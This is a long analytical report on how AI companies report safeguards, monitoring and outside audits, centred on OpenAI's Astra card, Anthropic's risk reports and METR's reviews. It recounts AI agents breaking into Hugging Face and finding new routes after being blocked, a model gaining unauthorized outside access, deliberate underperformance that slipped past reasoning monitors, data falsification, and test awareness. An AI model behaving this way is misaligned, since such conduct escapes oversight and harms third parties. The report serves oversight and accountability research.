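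In its account of the incident, OpenAI reports that models in a test it built afterward could be more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when given the production version's instructions and software. It also says that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

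The early-warning result doesn't directly support the claim, because the claim concerns the safeguards customers had in July and OpenAI tested the monitoring system it was using in late August. During its investigation, OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behavior involved. It doesn't say whether the tested system included those improvements. Any monitor tends to look good on an attack its developers have already studied, so a different attack would be a fairer test.

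A replay also can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. After OpenAI closed one route on July 5, the agents found others within days. If the review system had stopped one of their actions, they might have given up or tried something it didn't recognize. An early alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it, and OpenAI's staff had failed to act on the signs they saw in May.

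Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks may not be enough when a company runs many tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all runs would include an attack on outside systems without the production setup, and one in 200 would with it. A test with 2,000 runs would still produce about ten attacks using the production setup. In July, agents shared what they found, so one success could help many others.

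The claim is still plausible, because the models often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party, and a working monitor could have noticed this. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and chose which results to publish, at a time when it wanted to show that Astra was ready for release. The evidence would be stronger if an outside group ran the July safeguards, unchanged, on the complete records and reported their false alarm rate. Live exercises in which testers try to repeat such an escape by new methods would provide even better evidence.

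OpenAI can't measure a model's full hacking ability while a safeguard makes it refuse to hack, so it will sometimes have to turn such safeguards off for internal tests. For those tests, it needs isolation and monitoring that don't depend on how the model behaves.

### What companies could publish without helping attackers

Anthropic and xAI have named the attackers they plan for. Naming them gives a thief very little useful information and lets outsiders judge whether the protection suits the model. Protection against criminals may be enough for a model that mainly helps novices, but not for one that a foreign government would want to steal.

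Companies can also safely publish their certifications. Anthropic lists four, including ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks that a company's controls worked over a period of time. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI names ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, as one influence on its approach, but readers can't tell from that whether an auditor has certified the company. Certifications show that a company runs an organized security program, but not that the program would stop a criminal group from reaching the weights.

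In a study of how industries such as nuclear power and health care enforce security rules, RAND identifies compliance verification as one of four foundations, alongside leadership, clear requirements and enforcement. AI developers could make their audit summaries more useful by naming the auditor, stating what it examined, and giving the number of serious problems it found and how many remained unfixed. Anthropic disclosed that outside audits of its early ASL-3 design had produced "important suggestions," but not what they were or whether it adopted all of them.

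The most informative evidence would come from penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. For example, a company could report that a team started with control of one employee's laptop, had eight weeks, was caught on the ninth day and never reached the model weights. Publishing this would not reveal a weakness that an attacker could use. If the team did reach the weights, the company could delay publishing the result until it had fixed the problem and the same testers had tried again. Anthropic reports that it commissions such tests, but its ASL-3 report contains no results from them.

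Private testers can't fully imitate a foreign intelligence service, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified information about threats. Checking a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 would therefore probably require government testers. A company could publish that they had tested its security and what they concluded overall, without revealing their methods.

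OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident shows that a company can report a failure in detail, including dates, missed warnings and the time until detection. Anthropic's description of its penetration tests lacks these details. OpenAI published its account after Hugging Face had made the attack public, but companies could report on planned exercises in the same way.

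## Are safeguards reported in less detail than capabilities?

In Astra's system card, OpenAI states how many questions, tasks or targets it used for 18 of its 22 capability tests, but not for any of its seven tests of the safeguards against misuse. This supports the impression that companies explain capabilities more carefully than safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote more about Astra's alignment than about its capabilities, and Anthropic published 25 pages on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

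### Counting the tests in Astra's card

The table compares what OpenAI reports about Astra's abilities in biology, hacking and AI research with what it reports about safeguards against misuse. It counts each evaluation once, and the safeguards column includes two jailbreak tests from an earlier chapter of the card. Tests by outsiders have their own row. The counts cover only OpenAI's written descriptions, so they may miss details that appear only in a chart or table. The lengths are approximate.

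| | Capabilities | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main section | About 50,000 characters | About 31,000 characters |
| OpenAI's own tests | 22 | 7 |
| Tests with a described method | 22 | 7 |
| Tests with a stated number of cases | 18 | 0 |
| Tests with a human score for comparison | 5 | 0 |
| Tests with a margin of error | 0 | 1 |
| Tests with a numerical threshold | 10 | 0 |
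| Outside testers | SecureBio and Irregular | SecureBio and four unnamed organizations |

The safeguard results are hard to interpret because they omit the number of test cases. Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on severe biology requests. If that score is the share of safe answers and OpenAI used 500 requests, Astra failed once, and its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%. With 50,000 requests, it failed about 100 times, but its true failure rate would probably be below 0.25%. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of requests, which would not help an attacker.

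The row on human scores is less fair to the safeguards, because readers don't need to know how often human experts would refuse dangerous requests. It would be more useful to report how long skilled people take to get past the safeguards. OpenAI published this kind of figure for Astra's own attacks. In a supervised test, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and after 29 hours had a working attack on a version without some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. But readers don't know how long the four outside organizations spent trying to break Astra's safeguards.

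All ten numerical thresholds are for biology tests. For example, OpenAI set a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, and Astra scored 0.528. None of the hacking tests has a stated threshold, although OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking. OpenAI reached that rating by weighing many results, and it judged the safeguards sufficient in much the same way, but readers can see many more of the results behind the rating than behind the safeguards judgment.

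Outsiders can't easily repeat the capability tests or the safeguard tests. OpenAI used four public hacking benchmarks to test capabilities, but the released model's safeguards would block much of the work, so an outsider who ran the benchmarks would also be testing the safeguards. Outsiders do have access to the system they need for safeguard tests, as FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak costs shows, but they would have to write their own harmful prompts and might break the developer's rules by using them.

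Capability results from other companies have similar problems. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems or very large amounts of computing power, and others used settings that customers can't select. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

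### The alignment chapters are longer and more candid

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent unauthorized actions by Astra, so its chapters on alignment and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning also count as reporting on safeguards. Together they run to about 78,000 characters, more than 1.5 times the length of the capabilities section.

These chapters also give more of the details that the misuse section lacks. In one experiment, OpenAI had Astra answer 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge three times each, and told it to do badly on purpose. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model, even without an instruction to hide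 them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

OpenAI also published a warning from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, even though the warning makes Astra's results less reassuring. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo cautioned that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had only three days to test it and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

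OpenAI can therefore report on a safeguard in as much detail as on a capability. It did so for the model's behavior, a subject on which researchers might also want to publish scientific work. It gives less detail about the classifiers, account controls and security measures around the model.

### What page counts show about other companies

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, counted the pages in several companies' model documents. It counted pages on "frontier risk" tests, which mostly measure dangerous abilities, separately from pages on other safety tests, such as those that check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

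| Models | Whole card | Frontier-risk tests | Other safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 pages | 36 pages | 10.5 pages |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 pages | 16 pages | 7 pages |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | 8 pages | 2 pages |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | 1 page | 2 pages |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave two to four times as much space to frontier-risk tests as to safeguards and other safety tests. But Anthropic also published a separate 25-page ASL-3 report, which brings its total for safeguards and other safety tests to 35.5 pages, almost as many as the 36 on frontier risk. OpenAI and Google had less to explain at the time because they had not yet concluded that these models needed stronger protections. The page counts may therefore partly reflect how much each company was relying on its safeguards.

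Anthropic's accounts of Claude Opus 4's capabilities and safeguards are also fairly similar in quality. The Future of Life Institute rated the capability tests as highly detailed, with results for both people and other models, but noted that the hacking tests had no formal threshold. The ASL-3 report on safeguards has no pass mark either. It gives the size of several tests, but not of the final red-teaming.

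The gap was much wider for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google DeepMind published the model's scores on hacking tests but no figures for how well its safeguards worked against hacking or weapons misuse. Google has since narrowed the gap with a longer safeguards chapter in its Gemini 4 Argon report.

Longer documents can also make important results harder to find. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and even *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong commentary by a dedicated reviewer, skipped parts of it. According to Simula, the card includes a UK government finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection. Simula complained that Anthropic had reported these setbacks quietly, under a reassuring headline, and found comparable ones in OpenAI's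 documents for GPT-5.5. Both companies disclosed the evidence but didn't give it enough prominence.

### Tracing each claim to its evidence

Page counts and test sizes don't show whether the evidence supports a company's conclusion. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to check this by rebuilding OpenAI's argument. Two annotators listed every claim in the GPT-5 system card that the model could or could not do something, or that OpenAI had dealt with a threat. They then worked out which safety requirement each claim was meant to satisfy and settled disagreements with a third expert. They found 74 claims and 22 requirements, most of which OpenAI had never written down as requirements.

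The researchers drew some of these arguments as diagrams. Each diagram links a conclusion to a strategy for supporting it, and the strategy to the evidence. If there is no evidence, the conclusion doesn't follow. The diagram for "GPT-5 is fair" has one strategy, measuring the model's biases, and one piece of evidence, the model's result on a single benchmark.

In the diagram for biological and chemical risk, about half the evidence concerned safeguards. For biology, OpenAI also had several kinds of evidence about how much the model would help people. For chemistry, it had only one other piece of evidence, an assessment against its capability threshold, so its case on chemical weapons depended more heavily on the safeguards working. OpenAI discusses biology and chemistry together in the card, so a reader could easily miss this difference and assume that it had tested both equally well.

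This result counts against the idea that companies neglect safeguards in their cards, at least in the area OpenAI worried about most. But the method records only whether evidence exists, not how strong it is, so a special version for trusted experts counts as evidence just as a careful experiment would.

Outsiders can also misread what a company is trying to prove. Khuu and colleagues wrote that the main requirement was for GPT-5 to have "little to no" biological or chemical capability. OpenAI wasn't claiming this. It had treated the model as High capability in biology and argued that its safeguards would contain the risk. OpenAI could prevent such mistakes by publishing its own list of claims with the evidence for each. This would also save outsiders a lot of work, since Khuu and colleagues needed about ten hours of meetings for one 60-page system card.

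Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes scoring a company's public claims out of 100. An auditor rates eight aspects of a claim from 0 to 4. Safeguards and residual risk are worth up to 18 points, the most of any aspect, and evidence about capabilities is worth up to 14. The auditor separately states how much confidence the evidence deserves, because a well-organized document can still rest on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

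Under Samadi's rules for missing information, a company gets little or no credit for evidence it doesn't mention, even if that evidence exists internally. It can get partial credit for withholding something if it says what it withheld and why, and if readers can still follow the argument. By that standard, OpenAI would deserve some credit for explaining that it removed information attackers could use, but little where it left out the number of prompts in its refusal tests without explanation.

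Samadi acknowledges that the weights are approximate, and the worked example covers only one passage from OpenAI's framework, so it is unclear whether two auditors would score the same card similarly. The category ratings are probably more informative than the total, because in the total a good score for describing threats could offset a poor one for safeguards.

### Where the gap is widest

Companies report refusals and jailbreak tests in some detail, though with the omissions described above. They report much less about how well they can catch and stop misuse after a request gets through. OpenAI includes a table of results in Astra's card for its misuse monitor, which it tested on difficult examples from real use, past investigations and synthetic conversations. It doesn't say in the accompanying text how many examples it used or what catch rate it required. OpenAI also describes a monitor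 that watches for unauthorized actions by Astra in customers' conversations. It says that it set "conservative" thresholds and that the monitor may miss some cases, but it gives no catch rate in that description.

The tests in the alignment chapters only partly fill this gap. In one, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's internal systems while doing an ordinary coding task. A specialized monitor that could see everything Astra did caught nearly every successful attempt. But OpenAI's production system sometimes did not give such attempts the top priority that alerts the security team. OpenAI acknowledged these failures in the text but did not say there how often they happened. Customers' conversations could also look quite different from these tests.

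Security has the least public evidence. Astra's card gives a lot of detail about what a thief would gain from stealing the model, but almost none about how hard the theft would be.

Residual risk is the most serious omission, because the final decision depends on it. Readers can compare Astra's hacking results with OpenAI's definition of Critical, but they have no estimate of the residual risk and no standard to compare it with. Even perfect reporting on each filter would not provide either.

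### Why companies publish less, and what they could publish anyway

Some secrecy protects the safeguards, but attackers would gain very little from knowing how many prompts a company used or how many hours its testers worked. In its account of Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI withheld the product names, detailed settings and attack methods because some systems might still be vulnerable, but published how long the attacks took. It could report safeguard tests the same way. For example, it could say that testers spent 600 hours looking for jailbreaks and found three serious ones, then describe the methods once it had fixed the jailbreaks.

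Commercial secrecy affects much more than safeguards. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave OpenAI one point on 29 questions about the training data and computing behind o3 and o4-mini. The point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners could block it. OpenAI did not disclose how much energy or water it had used to train the models, although those figures wouldn't help anyone get past a filter. Its silence about parts of its safeguards may therefore reflect a general reluctance to disclose how it builds its products.

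Commercial pressure may still affect reporting on safeguards more than reporting on capabilities. A high coding score attracts customers, but a high false-alarm rate might drive them away. Competitors might also copy a good classifier if they knew how it worked. A company can still publish results, because a catch rate and the size of the test reveal very little about how it built the classifier.

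Safeguards are also harder to measure. Virology questions have correct answers, so researchers can compare a model's score with experts' scores. When researchers test safeguards, they have to anticipate people who will change their methods once they learn what fails. Estimating the harm that safeguards fail to prevent is harder still. Google DeepMind's safety report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, calls the company's harm estimates for weapons scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

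Companies already publish immature measurements of capabilities. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests in Astra's card and said that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It still set preliminary thresholds, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and published them with Astra's scores. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in the name of a software setting. Readers could see both the numbers and the reasons to doubt them. OpenAI could do the same for safeguards by publishing a preliminary target for its monitor's catch rate, along with the test's weaknesses.

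Companies may also be reluctant to commit to a number that others can hold them to. OpenAI writes that it will not accept further decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate their alignment, but it doesn't state the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scored comparison of companies' rules, found that developers keep discretion over important decisions. It concluded that without more specific commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

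Developers' reluctance to be specific about their safeguards is understandable, since the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed how a specific promise can be used against the company that made it. A fixed number can also mislead if attackers change their methods and the test no longer reflects the danger.

OpenAI published ten numerical thresholds for biological capabilities and none for safeguards, although under its own rules staff are supposed to set efficacy thresholds. Secrecy and commercial interests explain why companies withhold a classifier's design, and poor measurement explains why their estimates are uncertain, but none of these fully explains the difference. Reluctance to be held to a number explains it better, though outsiders can't prove a motive from the public documents. OpenAI could keep each safeguard threshold private during testing, then publish it after release with the result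 and the date staff set it. If the model had missed a threshold, OpenAI could explain why it released the model anyway, and readers could judge the explanation.

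## What have reviewers with inside access been able to confirm?

Since 2025, a few developers have let outside reviewers see some of the internal evidence that system cards leave out. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments four times in 2026 and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. But when it reviewed the company's case on misalignment in October, it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

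### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings, AI automating research, and chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated the first risk as low and supported the rating with eight claims. It argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed, and were unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways it had not discovered. It also argued that safeguards such as monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved in known ways or only in particular contexts. It claimed only that its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to work against a model that was misaligned in all contexts without anyone knowing.

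Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its statements against the company's systems or records.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. In effect, METR accepted an argument from inability, which can fail as soon as a more capable model arrives. Its agreement with Anthropic was therefore not a finding that the safeguards were sufficient.

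Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a low-risk result provides little evidence if the methods tend to produce one whether or not the risk is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 75% sure the risk is low, and that the methods produce a low-risk result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher. A low-risk result should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 82%.

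METR had a lower opinion of the monitoring because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public version made the monitoring look stronger than the full version did. METR could tell readers this without revealing the examples, while someone with only the public documents could not have known it.

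Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their wording and methodology after hearing from the company, but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had also acknowledged several weaknesses in its argument. It listed among the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believed.

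Anthropic allowed such a critical review to be published, which counts in its favor. But if a company can veto publication, the public may never hear about the reviews it blocks.

### Earlier reviews relied on evidence from outside the reports

METR had begun reviewing Anthropic's risk reports a year earlier. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. A reviewer with both can judge whether the redactions make the public version misleading.

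In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized them, and it knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR also used its own measurements of the model's abilities, so its review did not depend entirely on Anthropic's evidence. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

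METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

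Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January, and that this wasn't discovered until August. The model had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. The incident happened during testing, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use. But METR wrote its March and May reviews before anyone at Anthropic had identified the incident.

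Anthropic found the incident partly because of its work with METR. It had already searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three similar incidents in July, but while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

### Anthropic gave METR more access but redacted much of what it found

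On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement for much deeper access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The reviewers of the misalignment section had started work before this announcement and did not have such access.

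On November 5, METR published the results of a separate "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models that existed on July 15. But it said those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which gives poor warning if an informed reviewer can't be sure whether a model has passed it.

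Readers can't check METR's reasoning in much detail. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

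This is better than an unexplained redaction. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to put it together. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that other experts might interpret differently.

METR had less trouble with redactions in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from misaligned AI agents that these companies use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

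### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. One argument for such access is that outsiders usually test a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

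OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarizes their tasks, based partly on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
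| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | Saved versions of the model, plus training, test and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

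OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. These schedules explain why no findings from the pilots appear to have been published yet.

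Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for inside access. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

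Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will examine at least one such model, so it could find that the model deceives its testers and be unable to tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

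Apollo Research plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

These terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's earlier contracts did. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample terms under which assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. The agreement's terms were also confidential. Transluce can now tell readers in advance what it won't be allowed to report.

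### Did OpenAI deliver employee-level access?

Critics say OpenAI has given the assessors much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access. She said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

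OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

The critics are right that OpenAI did not keep its promise about access. Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but agrees that the promise was not kept, though he says OpenAI may have met its separate commitments under the White House Accord.

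Limited access may be enough for some reviews. METR probably doesn't need access to Slack to search one training run for misbehavior. But poor communication between OpenAI's teams contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and an assessor who sees only transcripts and monitoring records could easily miss a failure like that.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo would need to find the evidence itself, perhaps in records it isn't allowed to see. Without that evidence, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions.

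OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may also make employees cautious. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Korbak's account, reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak responded that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

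Whichever account is right, employees may now be unsure what they can safely tell an evaluator. An approved list could reassure the people on it, since they know OpenAI has authorized the contact, but it does little to help an employee who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list.

### How much assurance these arrangements give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which may benefit if companies commission more audits.

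At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what a company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

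The placements in the table are estimates based on these short definitions.

| Arrangement | Probable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment case | AAL-1 at most | The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report |
| METR's high-access assessment at Anthropic | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | METR saw extensive unpublished data, but on one subject |
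| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 if OpenAI provides the planned access | The work covers training, testing and internal use, but OpenAI controls much of the access |
| METR at OpenAI | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | METR can set its own priorities, but the first phase covers only one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2 | Transluce can see raw reasoning and use its own tests, but has six weeks and a selection of material |
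| Goodfire at OpenAI | Hard to place | Its main task is to help OpenAI improve its models |

None of these arrangements can rule out that a company has withheld something important, though that doesn't mean either company has. Anthropic did overlook a relevant set of transcripts, apparently by accident, and a reviewer who saw only the material it had already found could have made the same mistake.

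Reviews also go out of date quickly. METR published its October review 97 days after the date Anthropic's assessment applied to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and want the findings to expire when those conditions change. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six-week pilot falls well short of that, but Transluce's right to take disputes to a board committee is a step towards the clear escalation process that GovAI also recommends.

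### Safeguards that inside reviewers have not examined

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended AI behavior, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The published reviews by people with inside access have focused on unintended behavior and automated research, so they provide little evidence about the safeguards that companies rely on to release a model to the public.

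METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report don't cover the section on chemical and biological weapons, and no outside review of that section appears to be public. No reviewer with inside access has publicly confirmed that the 133 million contractor chats were the only ones Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers missed.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's four priorities is for outside assessors with partial inside knowledge to test whether its safeguards against misuse survive jailbreaks and prevent dangerous help with hacking and biology. But the first four assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the announced tasks covers the misuse classifiers that run when customers use Astra, OpenAI's account bans or its vetting of Daybreak members.

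Reviewers with inside access have also published no tests of weight security. The misalignment section that METR reviewed describes Anthropic's weight security, but the reviewers had only that description. They couldn't try to copy the weights or inspect the records of who had opened them.

A reviewer could check some of these claims without learning how the safeguards work. For example, a company could let the reviewer draw 10,000 random conversations from its records and check whether the required classifier had run on each. If it had run on all of them, the share of unprotected conversations would probably be below 0.03%. The reviewer would need to sample each product and user group separately, because an overall sample might miss a gap that affects only a small group, such as contractors.
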